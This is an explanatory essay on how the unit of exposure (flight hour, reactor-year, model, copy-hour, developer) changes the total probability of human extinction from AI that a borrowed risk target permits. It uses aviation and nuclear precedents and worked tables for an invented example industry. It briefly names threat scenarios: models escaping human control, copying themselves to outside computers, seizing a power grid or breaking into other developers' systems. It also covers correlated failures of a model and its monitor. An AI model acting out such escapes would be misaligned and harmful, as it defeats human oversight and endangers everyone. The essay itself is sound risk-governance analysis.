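# How the unit of exposure changes a tolerable probability of human extinction from AI

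## What a risk target is counted per, and how to convert it

A risk target is an upper limit on the probability or rate of a harmful event. Regulators set such limits for aircraft, nuclear power stations, ships and rocket launches. Some researchers have proposed similar limits for human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI), and they often borrow the number from one of those older fields. Any such number needs an exposure unit, also called the denominator, which is the thing or length of time it applies to, such as a flight hour, a year of running one power station, a space mission or a new AI model. Calculating the total risk a target permits also requires a horizon, which is the whole period over which one adds up the risk.

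The unit of a risk target can matter more than the number. One chance in a billion per hour permits 8,760 times as much risk as one chance in a billion per year, because a year has 8,760 hours. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews limits across several regulated industries and concludes that, other things being equal, a limit covering a shorter period should be stricter, because that period contains a smaller share of the overall risk.

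It also matters whether a limit is a separate allowance or a shared budget. Each source of risk gets a separate allowance in full, however many sources there are. A shared budget covers the total from all sources, and someone has to divide it by a rule of allocation. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rules for rocket launches moved from separate allowances to a shared budget. The old rules allowed 30 × 10⁻⁶, or 30 in a million, for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The newer rule allows 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, for all three combined. The old limits added up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁴, so the permitted total barely changed, but a launch company could now accept a little more of one danger in exchange for less of another.

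### Why proposals for AI borrow their numbers

Koessler and colleagues found three ways of choosing an acceptable level of risk: looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, copying other industries, and weighing costs against benefits. Most regulators appear to have copied other industries, which may explain why several use the same limit of one in a million per year for individual risk (the probability that a given person dies from a particular source).

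Anyone setting a limit for AI has little to start from besides other industries' norms, because past incidents provide little data. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that AI developers mostly state their limits as levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, so the field has no accepted probabilities of its own. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) makes other industries' norms the default, with developers expected to justify and document any significant departure. Koessler and colleagues themselves raise the main doubt about this default, which is that AI's benefits may not be comparable to those of any other industry. Regulators would then have to do the cost-benefit analysis that most of them have avoided.

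Risk comparisons can easily mix units of time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, reports that several AI risks have at least a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 even after mitigation, where a catastrophe means something like a million deaths. It calls that level unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. The 10% covers five years, but many regulatory limits are annual. At a constant rate, 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year. That is still enormous by the standards of aviation or nuclear power, so the conclusion holds, but the conversion might have changed the conclusion for a risk closer to the limit.

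Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) flag a mismatch of this sort in their own paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They estimate the total extra harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in a year and compare it with the one-billion-dollar threshold in SB-53, a Californian law. That threshold applies to a single incident. Most of the annual total comes from many small attacks, so it could exceed a billion dollars without any one attack meeting the threshold.

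### From one exposure to many

Suppose an activity consists of n exposures, each with the same probability p of causing the event. Suppose also that the exposures are independent, meaning that the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of another. The chance that one exposure passes without the event is 1 − p. The chance that all n pass is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. Therefore

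P(at least one event) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

When np is small, this is close to np. The exact answer never exceeds np, and it falls short by at most (np)²/2.

Multiplying an annual probability by the number of years overstates the chance of at least one event, and the error can become large over long periods. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a "100-year flood" has a 1-in-100 chance of occurring or being surpassed in any one year. Over 30 years, multiplication gives 30%, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.99³⁰, gives about 26%. Over 100 years, multiplication gives 100%, while the exact formula gives about 63%.

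If the exposures carry different probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the same reasoning gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this formula to estimate the chance that at least one of many queries draws a dangerous answer from a language model. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but the public then sends billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can become likely in use.

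For risks that run continuously it is easier to begin with a rate r, the expected number of events per unit of time. Cut a period T into m short slices, each carrying a probability of about rT/m. The chance of getting through every slice is (1 − rT/m)ᵐ, which approaches exp(−rT) as the slices shrink. So

P(at least one event in time T) = 1 − exp(−rT).

Epidemiologists use the same expression for infections that pass between patients, as in *A mathematical model and inference method for bacterial colonization in hospital units*. The product rT is an expected number of events, so it can be 3 or 350, while a probability can only approach 1.

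*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives an illustrative limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stays at that limit for 20 years, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the limit applies to each developer separately, and five developers reach it with independent risks, the chance within a single year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The framework defines risk tolerance as the aggregate level that society accepts, which suggests that developers share the 10%, but the example doesn't specify how to divide it among them.

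A shared budget B requires the individual risks to sum to at most B:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ B.

The union bound justifies this. The probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. A regulator who keeps the sum of the separate risks within B therefore keeps the total risk within B, without needing to know how the risks are related. With equal shares, each of n sources gets B/n, so doubling the number of sources halves each share. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure AI risk so that its accumulation across the industry stays visible.

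### When one unknown fact governs every unit

Independence is a good assumption for dice and a roughly good one for worn parts in different aircraft. It is a poor assumption for AI if there is shared uncertainty, meaning doubt about one fact that makes either all the units dangerous or none of them. This would be the case if every developer used the same training method and nobody knew whether that method produces systems that escape human control and kill everyone. Someone who gives probability p to the method producing such systems must assign a risk of p to each model. The total risk for 400 models is also p, and not the sum of their individual risks, because if one model is dangerous, they all are.

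A short formula covers the ground between the extremes. Let q be the probability that the common fact is bad, and let h be the chance that any one unit causes the event if it is. Each unit's overall probability is then p = qh, and the total for n units is

q × [1 − (1 − h)ⁿ].

If the bad case has probability q = 1 in 1,000, and each of n = 400 units would then have an h = 1 in 100 chance of causing disaster, the overall risk per unit is p = 10⁻⁵. Independent risks of that size would total 0.4%, but the formula gives 0.098%, just under the maximum of 0.1% set by q. If h is instead one in a million, the total is almost exactly np. Shared uncertainty keeps the total well below np only when there are enough units to make disaster likely in the bad case.

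In experiments on everyday failures, AI systems were far from failing independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) ran pairs of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks, through the same missions. With both agents on the same model, one failed 39.4% of missions and the other 37.2%. They failed together on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. At least one agent therefore failed on about 40% of missions, rather than the 62% expected under independence, and the second agent added less than one percentage point to the total. The first agent passed its work to the second, which could spread failures by itself, but the effect also appeared when agents worked in parallel and never saw each other's output. Using models from different vendors only partly reduced the link between failures. Even in the most weakly linked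 pairing, which used different vendors, the odds of one agent failing were about 18 times higher when the other had failed.

This pattern predates language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson in which programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) expect similar shared failures on a larger scale if essential institutions come to depend on the same models and infrastructure. However, none of the measured failures was a catastrophe, and a correlation found at failure rates near 40% may not hold for events with a probability of one in a billion.

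Models certified by the same safety argument also share any doubt about that argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the estimate is suspect when the chance of a flaw is much larger than the estimate. Suppose 400 models are each certified at a risk of 10⁻⁹ using one argument that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong. The certified risks add up to 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is far smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong.

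Shared uncertainty keeps the total risk near p, but it also makes a tiny p very hard to justify, so developers can't easily rely on it to meet a risk target. If one fact determines the outcome for every model, claiming a risk of 10⁻⁹ per model amounts to being 99.9999999% sure of that fact.

### One-time and yearly probabilities

A yearly probability suits recurring dangers such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, because the chance of suffering one grows with the length of exposure. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on how much weight to give the far future, contrasts these with transition risks. Its example is artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which might kill everyone, but the risk may not persist if humanity survives its arrival.

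Whether a risk is counted per year or per event affects the total over a longer horizon. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.53% a year. If that yearly rate continues for a century, the total is 41%. If the 10% belongs to a single transition, the total for the century is still 10%, and the risk need not be 0.53% in any actual year. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which makes rough starting estimates from historical comparisons, deals with this by giving separate figures for the risk per event, over 10 years and over 50 years.

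The philosopher David Thorstad prefers rates per period to totals because a small-looking change in the total can hide an enormous change in the rate (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, 2023). For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to fall to roughly two in a million, whereas many writers put this century's risk at 15 to 20%. Thorstad adds that people alive today have little control over risks in distant centuries. Both points are persuasive over a billion years but weaker over 20 years, when the same companies and regulators can act throughout. Over 20 years, an exposed person would also want to know the total.

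### Why extinction differs from repeated accidents

Accident limits work partly because accidents recur. Investigators study each one, regulators compare the count with the target, and the next aircraft or reactor is safer. Extinction, which Sienicki and Sienicki define as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*, can happen only once, and no one would be left to tighten the rules afterward.

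Flying and AI also differ in who bears the risk. Someone who flies twice as often takes roughly twice the risk and gets twice the travel, so a limit per hour of use keeps a passenger's risk roughly proportional to the benefit. Extinction from AI would also kill people who had never used it, and under a limit per hour of use, the permitted risk to them rises as other people use AI more.

There is also no record of past failures from which to estimate the risk. When n independent trials pass without the event, statisticians can usually exclude, at the 95% level, a probability above about 3/n. Four hundred models without a catastrophe would therefore exclude only a risk above 0.75% per model. Supporting a target of one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a catastrophe.

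Even this inference has a weakness, because, as *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out, observers can only ever find that their own species has survived. The nearly four billion years that life has lasted on Earth are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that sterilising disasters are rare. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) explores the effect with a toy model. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some past interval, and Q the probability that humans still appear or survive if it happens. Among histories that end with human observers, the share containing the catastrophe is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is about 9%, and if Q is zero, it is zero for any P below 1.

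*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the lack of data is a difference of degree. Engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and risk decisions often rest on imprecise and contested expert judgement. This is a fair answer to anyone who would ignore AI risk until there are data, but it helps less with enforcing a limit of 10⁻⁹, because a judgement that could be wrong by a factor of a thousand cannot show whether a model meets the limit.

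Better testing closes part of the gap. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But their method needs measured probabilities of the behaviour being forecast, which testers can get by sampling dangerous answers but can't get for extinction.

### The example industry

Converting a target for AI requires some numbers about the industry. The example industry has 5 developers, which together release 20 new models a year. Each model stays in service for one year, with 100,000 copies running around the clock, and the industry lasts 20 years. These numbers are invented and don't describe or forecast any real market.

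A copy is one running instance of a trained model, and a company can run many copies of the same model at once. A model-hour is one hour in which a given model is in service, and a copy-hour is one hour in which a single copy runs.

Suppose a rule limits the probability of extinction from AI to 10⁻⁹, the figure aviation uses as a limit per flight hour, but doesn't specify the unit of exposure. The rule then has at least seven possible readings. The table assumes that the risk is exactly at the limit and that the units are independent.

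| 10⁻⁹ for each… | Units in 20 years | Expected events | Probability of extinction over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole period | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 1 billion |
| year | 20 | 20 × 10⁻⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 50 million |
| developer per year | 5 × 20 = 100 | 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million |
| new model | 20 × 20 = 400 | 400 × 10⁻⁹ = 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 2.5 million |
| calendar hour | 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 | 175,200 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1 in 5,700 |
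| model-hour | 400 × 8,760 = 3,504,000 | 3,504,000 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻³ | about 1 in 290 |
| copy-hour | 3,504,000 × 100,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 3.5 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 350 | near certainty |

Simple multiplication is accurate enough in every row but the last. For copy-hours, it gives 350 expected extinctions, which is impossible because extinction can happen only once. The exact formula gives a probability of 1 − exp(−350), which is practically 1. Twenty models with 100,000 copies each make two million copies running at any moment, so a risk of 10⁻⁹ per copy-hour is 0.002 per calendar hour. At that rate, the average wait for extinction is 500 hours, or about three weeks.

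Different invented numbers would change only some rows. Ten developers instead of five, with the same 20 models a year between them, would double only the figure in the developer row. Ten times as many copies would change only the copy-hour row, where the outcome is already near certain.

If the uncertainty were completely shared, the figure in every row would be one in a billion (10⁻⁹). By the union bound, the figures that assume independence are upper limits, so each unit's true total lies between 10⁻⁹ and the figure in its row. Independence is least believable for copy-hours, because all 100,000 copies of a model share whatever flaws it has.

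A shared budget can also be converted into a limit for each unit. If the budget for the whole 20 years is one in a million, the limit is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year, 10⁻⁸ per developer per year, 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per new model and about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ per copy-hour. A sixth developer releasing four models a year would raise the number of models from 400 to 480 and lower the limit for each model to about 2.1 × 10⁻⁹, even if the other five developers changed nothing.

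## Aviation's limit per flight hour

The figure that papers on AI risk most often borrow is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, which comes from the certification of large airliners. A flight hour is one airplane flying for one hour. The limit is also per failure condition, meaning a dangerous state that one or more faults can produce, such as the loss of every cockpit display while flying in cloud. An airliner can have many catastrophic failure conditions, and the limit for each one is the full 10⁻⁹.

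### From one in ten million to one in a billion

The number goes back to Concorde, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a circular for manufacturers on how to show that aircraft systems are safe. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that problems with aircraft systems caused 10% of these, and concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million flight hours (10⁻⁷). This limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together, and the Concorde standard set no separate limit for each one.

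A budget like this is hard to check. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which includes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's version of the same guidance, explains that nobody can tell whether an airplane meets the target until engineers have analysed all its systems numerically. The British regulators found this onerous and somewhat impractical. They therefore assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share:

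10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It let engineers check one failure condition without waiting for results on the others, but the total risk now depended on how many conditions an airplane had, which nobody had counted. EASA's guidance describes the assumption of about 100 conditions as arbitrary. An airplane with 300 conditions, each at its limit, would have three times the total risk originally allowed and still meet every individual limit.

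The accident figures were also rough. An article in the aviation magazine Vertical starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s, attributes 10% of them to aircraft systems, and explains the 10⁻⁷ target as an improvement on the resulting rate. In both accounts, the target is based on a record of real accidents, and new aircraft must do at least as well. There is no such record for extinction from AI, so anyone who borrows the 10⁻⁹ limit has none of the inputs needed to calculate it.

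### What the FAA asks for besides the number

The FAA warns that its probability values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". They apply only to hazards that engineers can control statistically. Even a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The values support a qualitative requirement that no given catastrophic failure condition be expected to occur during the entire operating life of all airplanes of one type. If a type flies 100 million hours, a condition at exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of occurring. If the type has 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is ten.

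Manufacturers must also ensure that no single failure causes a catastrophe, and with narrow exceptions they can't avoid this rule by showing that the failure is improbable. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. An AI developer might find this rule harder to satisfy than the numerical limit. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and uses a second model to monitor it. To count these as two safeguards, the developer would have to show that no common flaw could defeat both. Paired AI agents tend to fail together, which suggests that this would be difficult.

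*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical way of certifying AI systems, cites the 10⁻⁹ limit as evidence that numerical safety limits can work for highly complex systems. It adds that there is no recorded commercial crash due to a failure in software certified under DO-178, the aviation software standard. That record may owe at least as much to disciplined engineering as to the numerical limit. For complex software-based systems, the FAA also relies on development assurance, a systematic search for errors in requirements, design and implementation. The agency describes a concern that methods suited to simpler equipment might not cover such systems adequately.

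### The limit across the world's jets

Commercial jets flew 78.3 million hours in 2025, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which leaves out military aircraft and those built in China or the former Soviet Union. At 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the permitted number of catastrophes from system failures would be

78.3 million × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 7.8 a year.

At 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, a single failure condition would cause a catastrophic accident somewhere in the fleet about every 13 years. The same fleet had 31 fatal accidents from all causes between 2016 and 2025, or about three a year. Airlines therefore do much better than the budget for system failures alone would require, which fits the FAA's warning that the values aren't goals.

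*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* presents 10⁻⁹ as the FAA's limit on the frequency of catastrophic accidents, which it restates as one event per 114,155 plane years. That figure is a billion hours divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, so it assumes nonstop flight. The 30,660 jets in service in 2025 averaged about 2,550 hours each, and at that rate a billion flight hours would take about 390,000 plane years. More importantly, the limit covers only one failure condition. If 100 conditions were each at the limit, there would be one catastrophe per 1,142 plane years of nonstop flight, or about 3,900 plane years of ordinary service. Across the 30,660 jets, that again comes to nearly eight catastrophes a year.

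Koessler et al. and Ziosi et al. quote the limit per flight hour but omit the 10⁻⁷ budget it comes from. Other AI papers change the unit slightly. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) gives the limit per "use hour", and *Bounding the Black Box* gives it per "working hour". The difference hardly matters for a flight control system, which works whenever the airplane flies. But it's unclear what an hour of use would be for an AI model with thousands of copies running at once.

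### Choosing an hour for AI

The example industry has 20 models in service at any time, with 100,000 copies of each. If the risk of extinction is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the annual risk depends on the kind of hour:

- Per calendar hour, it is 8,760 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 8.8 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 114,155.
- Per model-hour, it is 20 × 8,760 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 5,700.
- Per copy-hour, it is 2,000,000 × 8,760 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 17.5 expected events, which makes extinction within the year practically certain.

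The copy-hour is the closest match to a flight hour. EASA defines the average probability per flight hour as the predicted number of failures over the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours those airplanes fly. Two airplanes flying for the same hour therefore add two flight hours. If a model corresponds to a type of airplane, a copy corresponds to a single airplane. But applying aviation's limit to each copy-hour would allow a probability of human extinction that nobody could accept.

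Aviation has no comparable limit per calendar hour, though such a limit looks much more reasonable for AI. An average of about 8,900 jets were in the air at any moment in 2025, so aviation's budget of 10⁻⁷ catastrophes per flight hour permits about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per calendar hour across the fleet. That is nearly 900,000 times as high as a limit of 10⁻⁹ per calendar hour for AI. Aviation's practice therefore doesn't support such a strict limit on extinction, though there may be other good reasons for one.

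Hours may also be a poor measure of exposure to AI. A copy running on faster chips does more in an hour. Aviation's safety assessments leave out time in storage or in the workshop. A similar rule for AI might leave out training and internal testing, even though a dangerous model could already do harm then. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the risks could come largely from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model.

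The FAA does not let manufacturers average a risk over the whole flight if it arises in only one part of the flight. A fault that matters only during landing must have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight, even if the flight lasts ten hours and averaging would allow 10⁻⁸. Suppose the danger from an AI model arises at its release. Averaging over a year in service would permit a risk of 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ per release, whereas the FAA's approach would permit 10⁻⁹. For an industry releasing 20 models a year, the permitted annual risk would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ with averaging and 2 × 10⁻⁸ under the FAA's approach.

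The hour isn't always the best unit, even for airplanes. Boeing reports accident rates per million departures, and Voronoi's *Accident Rate by Aircraft Type* quotes Boeing's explanation that accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with other measures.

### Counting AI's failure conditions

Aviation regulators define a failure condition by its effect on the airplane and the people aboard, whatever its causes. In a worked example, the FAA adds the probabilities of all combinations of faults that could produce one condition and compares the sum with 10⁻⁹. A manufacturer therefore can't get a larger allowance by listing each cause separately.

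It isn't obvious how to apply this to AI. If human extinction is treated as a single failure condition, all routes to it must share the 10⁻⁹. In aviation, however, a crash is the result of a failure condition, such as the loss of flight controls. By that analogy, AI's failure conditions would be states that could lead to extinction, such as humans losing control of a model, and each would get its own 10⁻⁹. Someone would then have to decide whether loss of control is one condition or several, for example by counting a model that copies itself to outside computers separately from one that takes over a power grid.

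EASA's guidance excludes sabotage from the outside events that a manufacturer has to consider. An AI limit copied faithfully from aviation might therefore leave out terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon, which is one of the main dangers that AI developers try to assess.

The table shows the annual probability of extinction for the example industry if the conditions are independent and the risk from each is at its own limit of 10⁻⁹.

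| 10⁻⁹ per condition for each… | 1 condition | 10 conditions | 100 conditions | 1,000 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| calendar hour | 0.0009% | 0.009% | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| model-hour | 0.018% | 0.18% | 1.7% | 16% |
| copy-hour | near certain | near certain | near certain | near certain |

With 1,000 conditions and a limit per model-hour, the probability of extinction over 20 years is 97%, although every condition meets the one-in-a-billion limit.

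A shared budget would prevent this by keeping the total fixed. If all conditions shared 10⁻⁷ equally, ten conditions would get 10⁻⁸ each and a thousand would get 10⁻¹⁰ each. However, aviation's original budget is high for an event like extinction. Even per calendar hour, the strictest of the three readings, 10⁻⁷ permits a risk of 0.09% a year and 1.7% over 20 years.

Dividing a budget also requires a reasonably complete list of failure conditions, because a condition missing from the list gets no share of the budget but still adds to the risk. Aircraft engineers can draw on decades of accidents and on service experience with similar designs, while developers of a new kind of AI have much less evidence to use.

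### Why an hourly limit suits passengers

There is a good case for measuring aviation risk by use. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* argues that accident rates are better than yearly totals for judging trends, because the number of flights changes from year to year. A fixed limit on accidents per year would require each flight to become safer whenever more people flew. An hourly limit lets traffic grow as long as an hour in the air becomes no more dangerous for each passenger. The article in Vertical argues for measuring by the hour because time exposed to a risk "relates best to our lives". A 100-year life lasts about 876,000 hours, so one fatal accident per million hours is slightly less than one per lifetime spent entirely in the air.

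The risk of flying falls mostly on the people who benefit from it. According to Boeing, commercial jet accidents between 1959 and 2025 killed 30,434 people on board and 1,282 others on the ground or in other aircraft, so about 96% of the dead were on board.

Extinction from AI would kill non-users too, but a defender of the hourly unit could reply that non-users may also benefit, for instance from medicines that scientists discover with AI. If those benefits grow with use, perhaps the permitted risk should grow with use too.

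Extinction would end the benefits of AI. If the risk is 10⁻⁹ per copy-hour, the expected amount of use before extinction is a billion copy-hours, however many copies run at once. Running ten times as many copies would only use up those hours ten times faster. The example industry plans about 350 billion copy-hours over 20 years and could expect to complete about 0.3% of them. Aviation is different because the other 30,000 jets can keep flying after a crash, so more flying means more travel. Extra use of AI would increase the expected benefit nearly in proportion only while the total risk of extinction stayed small.

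Aviation planners also worry about the total number of accidents when traffic grows. In 2000, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that fatal commercial accidents could rise to nine a year by 2007. Two national commissions had already called for an 80% cut in the accident rate over ten years, and the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported that the fatal accident rate fell by about 65%. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which develops air traffic technology for Europe, aims to cut the risk per flight hour enough that the yearly number of fatal accidents involving air traffic management doesn't rise, however much traffic grows.

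Regulators could set an hourly limit for AI the same way, by first choosing a tolerable total risk and then calculating the rate. To keep the example industry's risk at 8.8 × 10⁻⁶ a year, the limit would have to be 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per copy-hour, two million times stricter than 10⁻⁹. If developers ran ten times as many copies, the limit would have to fall to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷.

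## Nuclear power's limit per plant and year, and Stuart Russell's use of it

Nuclear regulators mostly count risk by the year instead of by the hour. Their usual unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. Two of their main targets concern the reactor itself. One covers core damage, which is severe overheating of the fuel, commonly called a meltdown. The other covers a large release, which is the escape of a large amount of radioactive material into the surroundings.

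The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of 10⁻⁴, or one in 10,000, per reactor-year for core damage. Its benchmark is 10⁻⁵ for a release large and early enough to kill people nearby before they can get away. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommended the same 10⁻⁴ for core damage in existing reactors and 10⁻⁵ in new ones, with large releases at least ten times rarer. The benchmarks for releases are lower than those for core damage because most reactors have a containment building, which should hold radioactive material in after a meltdown. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about half the core melted but little radiation escaped.

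Other targets limit the risk to an individual. British regulators consider an annual risk of death above 10⁻⁴ unacceptable for a member of the public near a nuclear site, and one below 10⁻⁶ broadly acceptable. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety they add.

In 1986 the NRC instead tied its goals to the risks people already face. Accidents at a plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, and running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of death from cancer in the surrounding area. About 5 in 10,000 Americans then died in accidents each year and 2 in 1,000 died from cancer, so analysts usually convert the goals to yearly risks of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for accidents and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for cancer. The NRC uses these goals to guide its rules, and a plant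 doesn't automatically lose its licence for missing one.

### Reactor, site and fleet

Each reactor gets the core damage target in full, so these targets are separate allowances. Neither the US nor Britain sets a core damage limit for its national fleet, and nobody sets one for the world. The world has roughly 440 power reactors, including some in long-term shutdown. If all of them ran at exactly 10⁻⁴, the expected number of meltdowns would be

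440 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.044 a year,

or one about every 23 years. The chance of at least one in 20 years would be 59%. At the 10⁻⁵ recommended for new reactors, it would be 8%.

The industry's record is slightly worse than the older target. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, three accidents at large power stations (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) melted five reactor cores. That is a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ melted cores, per reactor-year.

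The two counts differ because three cores melted at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. One tsunami flooded the site and knocked out the power for cooling. Trouble at one reactor also spread to others. An explosion at Unit 1 damaged cables that workers had just laid to restore power to Unit 2, and hydrogen from Unit 3 travelled through shared pipework and blew up the Unit 4 building. Before the accident, analysts had usually studied one reactor at a time and assumed that the others on the site were working normally.

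Regulators responded mainly with engineering requirements. In 2012, the NRC ordered US operators to prepare to cool every reactor on a site at once after losing normal power. The IAEA's revised design standard of 2016 requires each reactor to have its own safety systems and designers to consider hazards that could affect a whole site at once. Canada's regulator went further by asking the operator of the Pickering station to assess the risk of the entire site. Most countries still have no separate core damage target for a site.

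Suppose a site has six reactors, each with a core damage risk of 10⁻⁴ a year. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one meltdown is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If they always fail together, the chance is only 10⁻⁴, but all six cores melt. The expected number of melted cores is the same in both cases, so a nuclear regulator has little reason to prefer the second. Extinction can happen only once, so the total risk is lower if all AI models share the same flaw than if they fail independently. But Fukushima is also a reason not to assess each model alone, because a failure in one might make others more dangerous. For example, a model that had escaped human control might break into another developer's computers.

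Britain applies its individual limits to a whole site, because someone living next to it is exposed to every reactor there. Hardly anyone lives beside two sites, so Britain can safely give each site the full allowance, and a new station elsewhere barely changes the risk to people near an existing one. This reasoning fails for extinction from AI, because everyone on Earth is exposed to every model, so each new model adds to everyone's risk.

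### The British limit applied to AI

Since extinction kills everyone, each person's yearly risk of dying from it equals the yearly probability of extinction. The British limits can therefore be applied directly to the probability of extinction, but we still have to choose what counts as a plant. The table gives the permitted probability of extinction over 20 years for the example industry, with its 5 developers and 20 new models a year.

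| Yearly limit | All AI shares one limit | Each developer counts as a plant | Each model counts as a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ (broadly acceptable below this) | 2 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 50,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 2,500 |
| 10⁻⁴ (unacceptable above this) | 0.2% | 1% | 3.9% |

A developer is in some ways the closest match to a nuclear site. Its models share staff, security and training methods, much as reactors on one site share operators and a coastline. But if the per-plant limit were applied to each developer, the total risk allowed would still grow with the number of developers.

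Even the strictest entry in the table allows more risk than Britain accepts from nuclear power. A yearly risk of 10⁻⁶ to each of the few thousand people living near a site amounts to a few thousandths of an expected death per year, while the same risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000. British regulators have a stricter target for accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people, and regard a yearly chance of 10⁻⁷ per site as broadly acceptable. This target seems a better one to use for extinction. It would permit a 2 × 10⁻⁶ chance of extinction over 20 years if all AI shared it, or 4 × 10⁻⁵ if each model counted as a site.

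### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, compares the risk from AI with that from nuclear power in Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, a newspaper interview from late 2025. He says that if people accept a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, they should accept a chance of extinction of only one in 100 million to one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

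For comparison, the same article gives industry leaders' estimates of the risk from AI: 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, 20% from Elon Musk and 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google. Whitworth describes these as probabilities of "catastrophic harm to humanity", which could include disasters that leave survivors.

In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, Russell started from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in a million a year, which is much stricter than the regulators' benchmark of one in 10,000. He said some plants achieve one in ten million. He explained the difference by saying he thought the industry had started at about one in 10,000 and had since improved by a factor of 100 or 1,000. The lower figures come from engineers' calculations, and experience can't confirm them, because 440 reactors with a yearly risk of 10⁻⁷ each would average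 one meltdown in about 23,000 years.

There is a case for starting from the meltdown risk that good plants can achieve instead of the minimum standard that regulators require. Russell's limit for extinction is 10 to 100 times stricter than his starting figure for meltdowns. Making the regulators' 10⁻⁴ stricter by the same factor would give a limit of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ a year, and AI would exceed that limit by a factor 1,000 times smaller than Russell said.

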